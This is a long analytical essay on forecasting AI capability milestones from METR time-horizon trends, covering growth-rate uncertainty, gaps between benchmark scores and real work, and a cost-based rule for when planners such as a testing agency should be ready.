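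The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which grow at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, the 50% horizon is projected to reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than under the simple trend.

The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because that horizon is shorter today and has more of its growth left when the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a quarter of its old pace at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives three years late, because the remaining year of growth takes four years. A milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives six years late.

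Slower compute growth has a smaller effect in one of their robustness checks and a larger effect in another. Halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%, when they add human researchers to the model. If the model allows the returns to compute to decline, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

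The most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. It rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do enough of the research to speed up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a loop begins.

Measured growth since 2025 has also outpaced part of the forecast. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, AI systems would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, by November 2027 even at 207 days per doubling. That is before the projected slowdown begins. The forecast for the 80% horizon is harder to dismiss. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026, which is 5.4 doublings short of a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI systems would reach a month in late 2027 and largely avoid the slowdown. At 207 days per doubling, they would still be short of a month when the slowdown begins,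 and it could delay them by years.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

METR accepts one theoretical argument for an eventual speed-up. An AI system that could do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so growth must speed up before such a system is built, if it ever is. The argument does not establish when the speed-up would start, and one that starts after a milestone is reached would not change the date of that milestone.

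The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model with a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which plays a role similar to that of g. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "automated coder", roughly a system that can take over an AI company's programming, between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for estimating the parameter.

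The simple formula easily produces such a span. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, with a first doubling of four months, AI systems reach 125 years of work at the end of 2028 if each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and in 2050 if each takes 27% longer. By comparison, a tenfold error in every measured horizon moves the date by 13 months if the doubling time stays at four months.

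The main evidence that growth has already sped up is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, a feedback effect that Whitfill and colleagues excluded.

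There are several reasons to be cautious about the recent acceleration. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

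It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress changed pace or made a single jump. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the points quite well.

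A one-time jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, much as a constant-factor error would. If the jump is worth six months of progress, a milestone five years away comes six months sooner. If the growth rate doubles and stays there, the same milestone comes two and a half years sooner. The two cases look similar on the chart until more models come out.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to a Russian-language news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of this 17% difference may come from differences between the two versions of the index.

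If five index points still correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, ten doublings would take 3.6 years at 14 points a year, three years at OpenAI's rate, and 1.9 years if the 14-point pace increased 1.9-fold, as Anthropic's pace did. The conversion is rough, but the time needed depends heavily on whether Anthropic's speed-up is typical of the leading developers and whether it lasts.

Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". Thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, disagrees with the project and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when these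 events take longer.

### Pauses in training

Companies and governments can also decide to slow AI down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. METR's original trend covers 2019 to 2025, a period with no comparable pauses, so extending it means assuming that nobody will deliberately slow development.

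A complete pause delays every later date by the length of the pause, whatever the doubling time. A two-week delay is far smaller than the other errors in these forecasts. A pause by one company might not move the trend at all, because the trend follows the best model from any developer. A lasting agreement to develop more slowly would matter more. If it doubled the doubling time, the remaining wait would also double.

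This uncertainty differs from the others because the forecast can affect the outcome. If a trend points to a dangerous capability next year, people may slow down in response, and the capability then won't arrive by the forecast date. Thezvi expects his own timelines to lengthen if companies or governments act together. A planner can treat a slowdown as a separate scenario with its own probability, which can't be estimated by reanalyzing old measurements.

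### How past extrapolations did

METR's long-run trend underpredicted progress in the year after METR published it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At the trend's doubling time of 207 days, the best system's horizon should have reached about 3.2 hours by early February 2026. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at 12 hours, which the trend would not have reached for about another 13 months.

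Lee warned in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Measurement error could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. With METR's noise correction, Opus 4.6 is still nine months ahead of the trend. The estimate from private tasks is 5 hours 20 minutes with the same correction, which is five months ahead, and the lower end of the original interval is four months ahead. For error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measurement alone to explain the whole gap, its horizon would have to be nearly four times longer than measured.

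The miss came from using the wrong growth rate. A constant-factor error cannot explain it, and the target did not contribute to it. METR's original study already included a better rate, a doubling time of 143 days based only on models from 2024. At that rate, the horizon in February 2026 would have been a little over five hours, close to the corrected estimate from private tasks.

In its January 2026 reply to critics, METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, whereas a doubling time of 207 days would give a factor of 2.5. METR still defended the long-run rate and the 2030 date for the one-month milestone. If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, the doubling time would have to average about 19 months to delay the milestone until 2030.

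People who follow the field closely have made the same kind of mistake. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, whereas METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic's overall pace.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, though assessments of it have changed with each new model. The scenario includes a curve for the 80% horizon that rises faster than an exponential and reaches four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR had measured its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against the curve, because no model released that year seemed likely to do eight times better. A third noted that the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of the month. The best score was 75%, up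 from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so progress had been about half as fast as predicted.

The user was right about 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, so the curve was nearly six times too high at the end of the year. But Mythos Preview reached four hours early in 2026, a few months later than the curve predicted. Doubling GPT-5's 25-minute horizon every 207 days would have put four hours in June 2027. The faster curve predicted the four-hour date much more accurately than the exponential did.

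Actual progress has since fallen further behind the scenario. Naam writes that the scenario's chart has AI systems completing tasks that take months by now, in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is one working week. METR's 80% horizons have usually been about five times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly one working day. If "months" means two months, or about 40 working days, the chart is about 40 times too high. The scenario correctly predicted that growth would speed up but overestimated how much, so its main error was in the growth rate.

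Naam finds a larger error when he compares the scenario with the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google give their agents, instead of with benchmark tasks. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By that measure, the scenario overstates task length by more than a factor of 100, though Naam acknowledges that it anticipated a gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Thezvi compares the scenario with the speed of AI research and puts reality several months ahead of the scenario.

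## From a test score to an effect in the world

Naam and thezvi disagree about *AI 2027* largely because one judges it by task length and the other by the speed of AI research. Every forecaster has to choose a measure. A time horizon is a test score, but a planner usually cares about an effect, such as an AI company needing fewer programmers or a criminal getting expert help.

In the formula for the milestone date, this choice is the target, T. If the effect requires a horizon m times as long as the forecaster assumed, then

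shift in the milestone date = D × log₂(m)

A measured horizon that is m times too high shifts the forecast date by as much as a target that is m times as long. For example, if a forecaster changes the milestone from a month of work to a year, the target becomes 12 times as long. The date then moves 14 months later if the horizon doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace, or 25 months later if it doubles every seven, which is METR's figure for the long run.

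### Gaps with a known size

METR's main figure is the time horizon at 50% success on software tasks, with task lengths based on how long the tasks take people who are new to the code. The table shows how much later a milestone arrives if the planner needs a stricter standard.

| What the planner needs | Horizon is shorter by | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
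| 80% success | 4–6 times | 8–10 months | 14–18 months |
| Task lengths based on maintainers' speed | 5–18 times | 9–17 months | 16–29 months |
| Work done by looking at a screen | 40–100 times | 21–27 months | 37–47 months |

If a planner needs two of these at once and the gaps are independent, the factors multiply and the delays add. For 80% success at maintainers' speed, the combined delay is 17 to 27 months at the faster pace and 30 to 47 months at the slower one.

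All these conversions assume that the stricter horizon grows as fast as the main one. The horizon at 80% success has done so thus far, though both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but warns that progress on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon by flattening the curve.

Kwa and colleagues measured the gap between contractors and maintainers only once, so its growth rate is unknown. In one case, a contractor took 81 minutes to make a repair that took a maintainer five. If the gap shrinks to a factor of two to four for a month of work, the delay is 4 to 8 months at the faster pace and 7 to 14 months at the slower one.

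The evidence on screen-based work comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were 50 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tests of computer use, horizons were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. This lag agrees with the delay the table gives for a doubling time of four months. The estimate is rough, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score and METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length.

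METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Suppose AI systems have a 40-hour horizon in software and one 50 times shorter, or 48 minutes, in some other kind of work. They need 2.1 more doublings to reach 167 hours in software and 7.7 in the other work. If both horizons double every four months, the other work reaches 167 hours 23 months after software does. If software still doubles every four months but the other work doubles every seven, the lag is nearly four years. At Tesla's rate, it is 12 years.

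METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, so fields with slower growth may be missing from the comparison.

### Passing the tests and being useful

Even within software, a solution can pass its tests and still need a lot of work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, about what its one-hour horizon would suggest, since the tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. But when researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, they found none that a project could accept unchanged. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. The researchers estimated that even the solutions that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work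 on average.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had adopted, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

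The Decoder reports the same result as time horizons, giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it means maintainers' approval. A sixfold difference delays a milestone by about 10 months if horizons double every four months, and by about 18 months if they double every seven. METR considers these horizons less stable than its main results because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

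It is unclear whether this gap is growing. The share of solutions that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The data therefore fit a constant gap about as well as a widening one. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because METR gave the AI systems a single attempt, whereas human developers can respond to a reviewer's comments.

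### What happened when developers used AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) directly measured AI's effect on people's work. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

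Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

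Figures from Anthropic suggest a much larger effect. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

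These results show how easily a forecaster can choose the wrong target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. A forecaster who expected AI to speed up expert programmers at that horizon would have announced the milestone just before the first trial found a slowdown. If the speed-up required a five-hour horizon, the forecast would have been about nine months too early, assuming horizons double every four months.

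To predict a speed-up from a time horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI system, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR's time-horizon tests don't measure these times.

### Messier tasks

Real work is often messier than a test. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or an irreversible mistake, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

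AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But the systems improved equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

This is good evidence that moderate messiness delays a milestone without changing the growth rate. It is weak evidence about very messy work, because METR had no such tasks. Extending the 8-point rule to a research paper with a messiness score of 9 would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 3%, and a score of 10 would make the chance negative. The rule therefore doesn't hold for much of the work that planners care about. METR also chose features it expected to trouble the AI systems of the time,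 so later systems may handle them differently.

### When no factor is enough

Some jobs are worth handing to AI only if it almost never fails. For example, METR says that work where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot may require a success rate of 98% or more.

METR's curve does imply a 99% horizon. If r is the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, the formula for the curve gives

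ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons = r^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ r^3.3

With r between 4 and 6, the 99% horizon is about 100 to 380 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Requiring 99% rather than 50% success would therefore delay a milestone by 27 to 34 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by 46 to 60 months if it doubles every seven.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which METR cannot check near 99%. METR estimates that checking it would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 98% of its attempts at the 82 shortest tasks in METR's suite, and two broken tasks among them would be enough to explain the failures.

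A 50% success rate may be enough if failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. Retries help less than they would if attempts at the same task were independent. Four independent tries at a 50% chance would succeed at least once 94% of the time, but GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited retries would have solved only about two thirds of them.

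Test scores are even harder to convert into effects on work done with other people. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve colleagues. METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean for a three-year project. The AI system might need as much feedback from a manager as a person does, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve interaction with a person, so its data cannot show which is correct.

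Unclear goals cause a similar problem, because a test needs a definition of success before it can produce a score. Even when the goal is clear, AI systems can struggle if they get little feedback along the way. Kwa and colleagues found that two of the hardest tasks for their length required the system to guess a hidden function when each attempt to gather information counted against it. In half of the 32 failed o1 runs they reviewed, the model abandoned the task too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. Newer systems may have improved at this, but better scores on clearly defined tasks don't show that they have.

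In some fields the available measure of task length hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR does not treat 1,000 minutes as the model's real time horizon. A question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the video.

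More surprisingly, on a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, even though price should reflect working time. METR has no explanation. A forecaster can still track the success rate in such a field, but cannot extrapolate from it to tasks that take a month.

### Whether hours are the right unit

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, argues that time is the wrong unit for many kinds of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but calling Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard makes little sense. A task can be difficult because it requires physical effort, a lot of calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and according to the essay, hours probably can't measure all of these on one scale.

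The essay also argues that tests favour the skills AI already has, and it compares predicting transformative AI from progress on METR's tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Whoever writes an automatically graded task must already know what a correct answer looks like, and developers can train an AI system on any task with a known answer. Scientific discovery often starts without that knowledge.

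One reply below the essay is that METR's trend is an observation and doesn't depend on a theory of difficulty. Researchers have long predicted AI performance from the computing power used in training without fully explaining why the relation holds. One of the original researchers pointed to the study's checks on messy tasks and real software problems, and commenters cited similar trends METR found in other fields. The essayist answered that these checks are narrow compared with the question of when AI will be able to transform the world.

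The reply defends the trend in software, which has continued through several generations of AI systems, better than it defends the target. A forecaster could predict the 2028 software horizon correctly and still not know how many hours on METR's scale correspond to inventing a new field of science, or whether any number does. Epoch AI gives a simpler example of how poorly hours transfer between tasks. AI systems could find information in texts that would take a person days to read, while the best systems scored only a little over 40% on computer tasks that took people about two minutes.

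An error in the target can also make a forecast too late. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. If a month-long project splits easily into independent one-hour pieces, AI systems with a horizon far below 167 hours could do it.

### Different milestones, different dates

METR's target of one month comes partly from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that an AI system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is narrower because it covers only software and research tasks. They still could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon at 50% success would be capable of catastrophic harm.

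The same paper gives a much lower threshold for AI automating a substantial part of AI research, which it predicts will happen once the best horizons reach tens of hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is already in that range. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, is some evidence that the threshold was about right.

The AI Futures Project's automated coder is a more demanding milestone because it has to take over a company's programming. It must work on the company's own code, where it should be compared with experienced maintainers, and be reliable enough to work without them. A forecaster therefore has to add a delay for each requirement, and the date still depends heavily on whether capability growth speeds up.

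The philosopher Toby Ord makes forecasts about transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Reaching this milestone depends on how people use AI as well as on its capabilities. Companies have to adopt it, governments have to permit it, and much of the economy's work is physical. These delays add directly to the date, so if adoption takes five years, the milestone comes five years later whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven.

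Two forecasters can therefore agree on every measurement and still give different dates. Suppose both accept a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. The table shows how long after that date each of four milestones would arrive, using a factor of five for 80% success and a factor of ten for maintainers' speed.

| Milestone | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
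| One-month tasks, 50% success | 8 months | 14 months |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 18 months | 31 months |
| One-month tasks, 80% success, maintainers' speed | 31 months | 54 months |
| Tasks of 125 years, 50% success | 50 months | 88 months |

At four months per doubling, a forecaster who uses the first milestone expects it in May 2027, while one who uses the third expects it in April 2029. Better measurements of the trend would not remove this difference, because the forecasters are predicting different events.

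For the agency whose testing centre takes 18 months to build, this choice of success rate matters more than the doubling time. If the centre has to catch systems that could help a criminal who can try many times, 50% success is probably the relevant standard, and the agency is already late to start building under either doubling time. If the centre has to test systems before companies let them replace experienced staff, the agency has at least 13 months before it must start building.

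## Choosing when to be ready if the date is uncertain

The agency can calculate a start date for its testing centre under each doubling time and success rate, but it can build the centre only once and must commit before anyone knows which calculation is right. If it plans only for its best guess, it ignores the possibility that being late is much worse than being early.

Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs a, for staff and equipment with nothing to test, and each year of being ready too late costs b, for the harm from systems that nobody could test. Let F(r) be the probability that the milestone arrives by date r. Now consider getting ready one day later than r. With probability F(r) the milestone has already arrived, and the delay adds a day of lateness. With probability 1 − F(r) it has not, and the delay saves a day of idleness. Postponing pays until the expected loss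 equals the expected saving:

b × F(r) = a × (1 − F(r)), and so F(r) = a / (a + b)

The best readiness date is therefore the date by which the milestone has a probability of a/(a + b) of having arrived.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. According to Seiringer, Altendorfer and Uzsoy (*Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions*, 2025), Weeks showed in 1979 that a factory faces the same problem when it decides how much time to allow for an order. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a similar problem for electricity grid operators, who must decide how much reserve power to hold.

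If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early (b = 9a), the planner should be ready by the date when there is a one in ten chance that the capability has arrived. Suppose the median forecast is mid-2032 and the uncertainty follows a normal curve. The 10% point is then 1.28 standard deviations before the median, so the planner should be ready by March 2031 if the standard deviation is one year, and by August 2028 if it is three years.

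The lead time is the time from deciding on a preparation to completing it. If it is two years, the first planner can wait until March 2029 to begin, while the second should have begun in August 2026, even though both have the same central forecast. The table extends the example to other cost ratios.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Probability of arrival by the best date | Best date, standard deviation of 1 year | Best date, standard deviation of 3 years |
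|---|---|---|---|
| one ninth | 90% | October 2033 | May 2036 |
| the same | 50% | mid-2032 | mid-2032 |
| 3 times | 25% | October 2031 | June 2030 |
| 9 times | 10% | March 2031 | August 2028 |
| 99 times | 1% | March 2030 | July 2025 |

A larger error in the forecast date is a reason to be ready earlier when being late would do more harm than being early. If both would do equal harm, the size of the error doesn't change when to be ready.

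People can agree on the forecast and still disagree about a and b. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may differ in how they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation.

Errors in measured capability affect the decision through the standard deviation of the date. With a doubling time of 207 days, a constant-factor error would have to be nearly 40-fold to move the date by three years. A planner whose standard deviation is three years is therefore probably unsure about the growth rate or the target, not just about how capable today's systems are.

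### What better measurement is worth

Even a planner who chooses the best date will usually be early or late. With a normal curve, the expected cost at the best date is

expected cost = (a + b) × s × φ(z)

where s is the standard deviation in years, z is the number of standard deviations between the best date and the median, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. When b = 9a, this comes to about 1.76a for every year of standard deviation. Cutting the deviation from three years to one lowers the expected cost from 5.3a to 1.8a and saves about 3.5a. Better measurement would then be worth buying if it costs less than three and a half years of keeping the preparation idle.

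Using the existing forecast properly saves even more. A planner whose forecast has a three-year standard deviation and who aims for the median, mid-2032, has an expected cost of 12a. Moving the readiness date to August 2028 saves 6.7a without any new measurement. In experiments with the newsvendor problem, people tend to order too close to average demand, so planners may well aim too close to the median date.

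The value of a measurement also depends on which error it removes. Suppose uncertainty about today's horizon contributes a standard deviation of one year, and uncertainty about growth and the target contributes 2.8 years. If the errors are independent, their variances add, for a total standard deviation of about three years. Measuring today's horizon perfectly would reduce the total only to 2.8 years and save 0.3a. Almost all of the possible saving comes from learning about growth and the target.

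The better measurement also has to arrive in time. Suppose the planner with the three-year deviation could start in November 2026 but waits a year for the result. The expected saving falls from 3.5a to about 1.1a, because there is a one-in-three chance that the readiness date based on the new result will be too early for the planner to meet. If the measurement takes two years, waiting costs about 0.8a more than starting without it. The planner could avoid some of this loss by starting at once and slowing down later if the result allows it.

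Information about the date has no value if every plausible result leads to the same choice. This follows from what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer to a question should make it without waiting for the answer. The agency was in this position in autumn 2026, when its centre would be late for the one-month milestone under either doubling time.

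A long lead time has much the same effect. If a preparation takes ten years, the planner in the example would be right to wait only if the better measurement moved the median to 2038 or later, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Paying for that measurement makes little sense, even though the date is very uncertain.

Sarma and colleagues say that the difference between arrival in 2027 and in 2030 is "of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. That is true of a project that takes five years, which should start now in either case. But if a project takes one year, the planner has to start immediately for a 2027 arrival and can work on something else first for a 2030 arrival.

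### Testing the assumptions

The rule assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the general result that the best single forecast under such costs is a quantile, the point below which a chosen share of the probability lies. If costs grow with the square of the error, the best forecast is instead an expectile, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains for call centres. In the third case below, being late costs the same however long the delay.

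| How costs grow | Best date, standard deviation of 1 year | Best date, standard deviation of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the error, b = 9a | March 2031 | August 2028 |
| With the square of the error, b = 9a | August 2031 | November 2029 |
| One-off loss of 9a for any lateness | November 2030 | November 2029 |

With squared costs, the planner waits longer because being many years early becomes very expensive. With a one-off loss, the planner should be ready once the yearly chance of arrival, given that the milestone hasn't already arrived, reaches a divided by the loss, which is 11% in this example. Wider error can move that date later as well as earlier. With a standard deviation of six years, the best date moves later, to March 2031, because the chance of arrival in any one year is so small that an extra year of readiness adds little protection.

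For the testing centre, proportional losses fit best if harm builds up while people use untested systems. If the main danger is a single release that does irreversible damage, the one-off loss fits better.

The normal curve is also only an approximation. With a three-year deviation, it gives a 3% chance of arrival before November 2026. If the milestone has not arrived by then, the planner has to remove that 3% and rescale the rest. The best date for b = 9a then moves from August 2028 to February 2029, so the deadline for starting a two-year preparation moves from August 2026 to February 2027. In November 2026, the planner would still have time to start, but only three months. For a cost ratio of 99, the table's date of July 2025 mainly reflects the curve's poor fit at its early end.

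If the milestone arrives very soon, a slow preparation cannot help. In this example, a two-year project that starts in November 2026 has about a 9% chance of finishing too late, and a five-year project has about a 40% chance. If a late project is worthless, the planner should judge it by the cases in which it finishes in time. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work, within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to compress much of their preparation radically, and it might still come too late altogether. A planner can prepare for an early arrival with a smaller, faster project, but starting the slow project sooner will not fully cover that possibility.

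Preparations can also become outdated. The planner who aims for August 2028 will on average be ready about four years early, and a centre built for the AI systems of 2028 may be of little use for those of 2032. If keeping it up to date doubles the yearly cost of being early, the probability in the rule rises from 10% to 18% and the best date moves to October 2029. The planner may do better to complete only the slow parts early, such as the building and the legal powers, and buy equipment later.

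False alarms can also damage the agency's credibility. A planner who follows the rule with b = 9a will be ready before the milestone nine times out of ten. If the agency tells the public that it expects dangerous systems by August 2028, it will probably be wrong, and people may take its next warning less seriously. It can limit this loss by saying instead that it is preparing for a one-in-ten chance that they will arrive by then. Any remaining loss should be included in a.

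Sometimes acting early does more harm than acting late. A company that dismisses its programmers before AI can do their work may lose knowledge it cannot recover. A legislature that writes today's tests into a law that is hard to change may be stuck with them for years. If acting a year early does nine times as much harm as acting a year late, the best date is the one by which arrival is 90% likely, so a wider error means waiting longer. The planner with the one-year standard deviation would act in October 2033, and the one with the three-year standard deviation in May 2036. A government might therefore build a testing centre early but postpone a permanent technical standard.

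### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to much wider errors. He argues that people should spread their probability for when AI will transform the world over a wide range of dates, rather than commit to short or long timelines.

Ord gives two reasons against a narrow forecast. First, well-informed people disagree strongly, so anyone who makes a narrow forecast is assuming that equally informed people are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Second, many of those people are very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, widely regarded as a leading advocate of short timelines, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.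 Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

If b = 9a, the cost rule puts the best readiness date at the 10% point, where an 80% interval begins. That is 2027 for Kokotajlo and about 2029 for Ord, although their medians are eight years apart and Ord's milestone is somewhat more demanding. Whether the interval ends in 2050 or 2126 doesn't affect this date. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best dates are the medians, 2030 and 2038. People with very different timelines can therefore agree on urgent precautions and still disagree about projects for which being early is about as bad as being late.

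Ord also converts Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, which gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing.

He warns governments against picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it probably won't clear before the events themselves, when only the crudest responses will be left.

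Ord recommends hedging against early arrival because the world is least prepared for it. This means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, as the cost rule does when b is larger than a. He thinks governments and most of society hedge far too little. Specialists who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and end up betting on an early date.

His other recommendation is to invest in some projects that pay off late, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, from planning to influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have:

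expected value = value if finished in time × probability of finishing in time

A five-year project with an 80% chance of finishing in time is a better choice than one that is certain to finish in time if the five-year project would do more than 1.25 times as much good. Ord thinks that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still their best about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

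Long-term projects also have to work in a world that differs from today's. By 2035 other companies may lead in AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord is therefore less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's companies and politicians.

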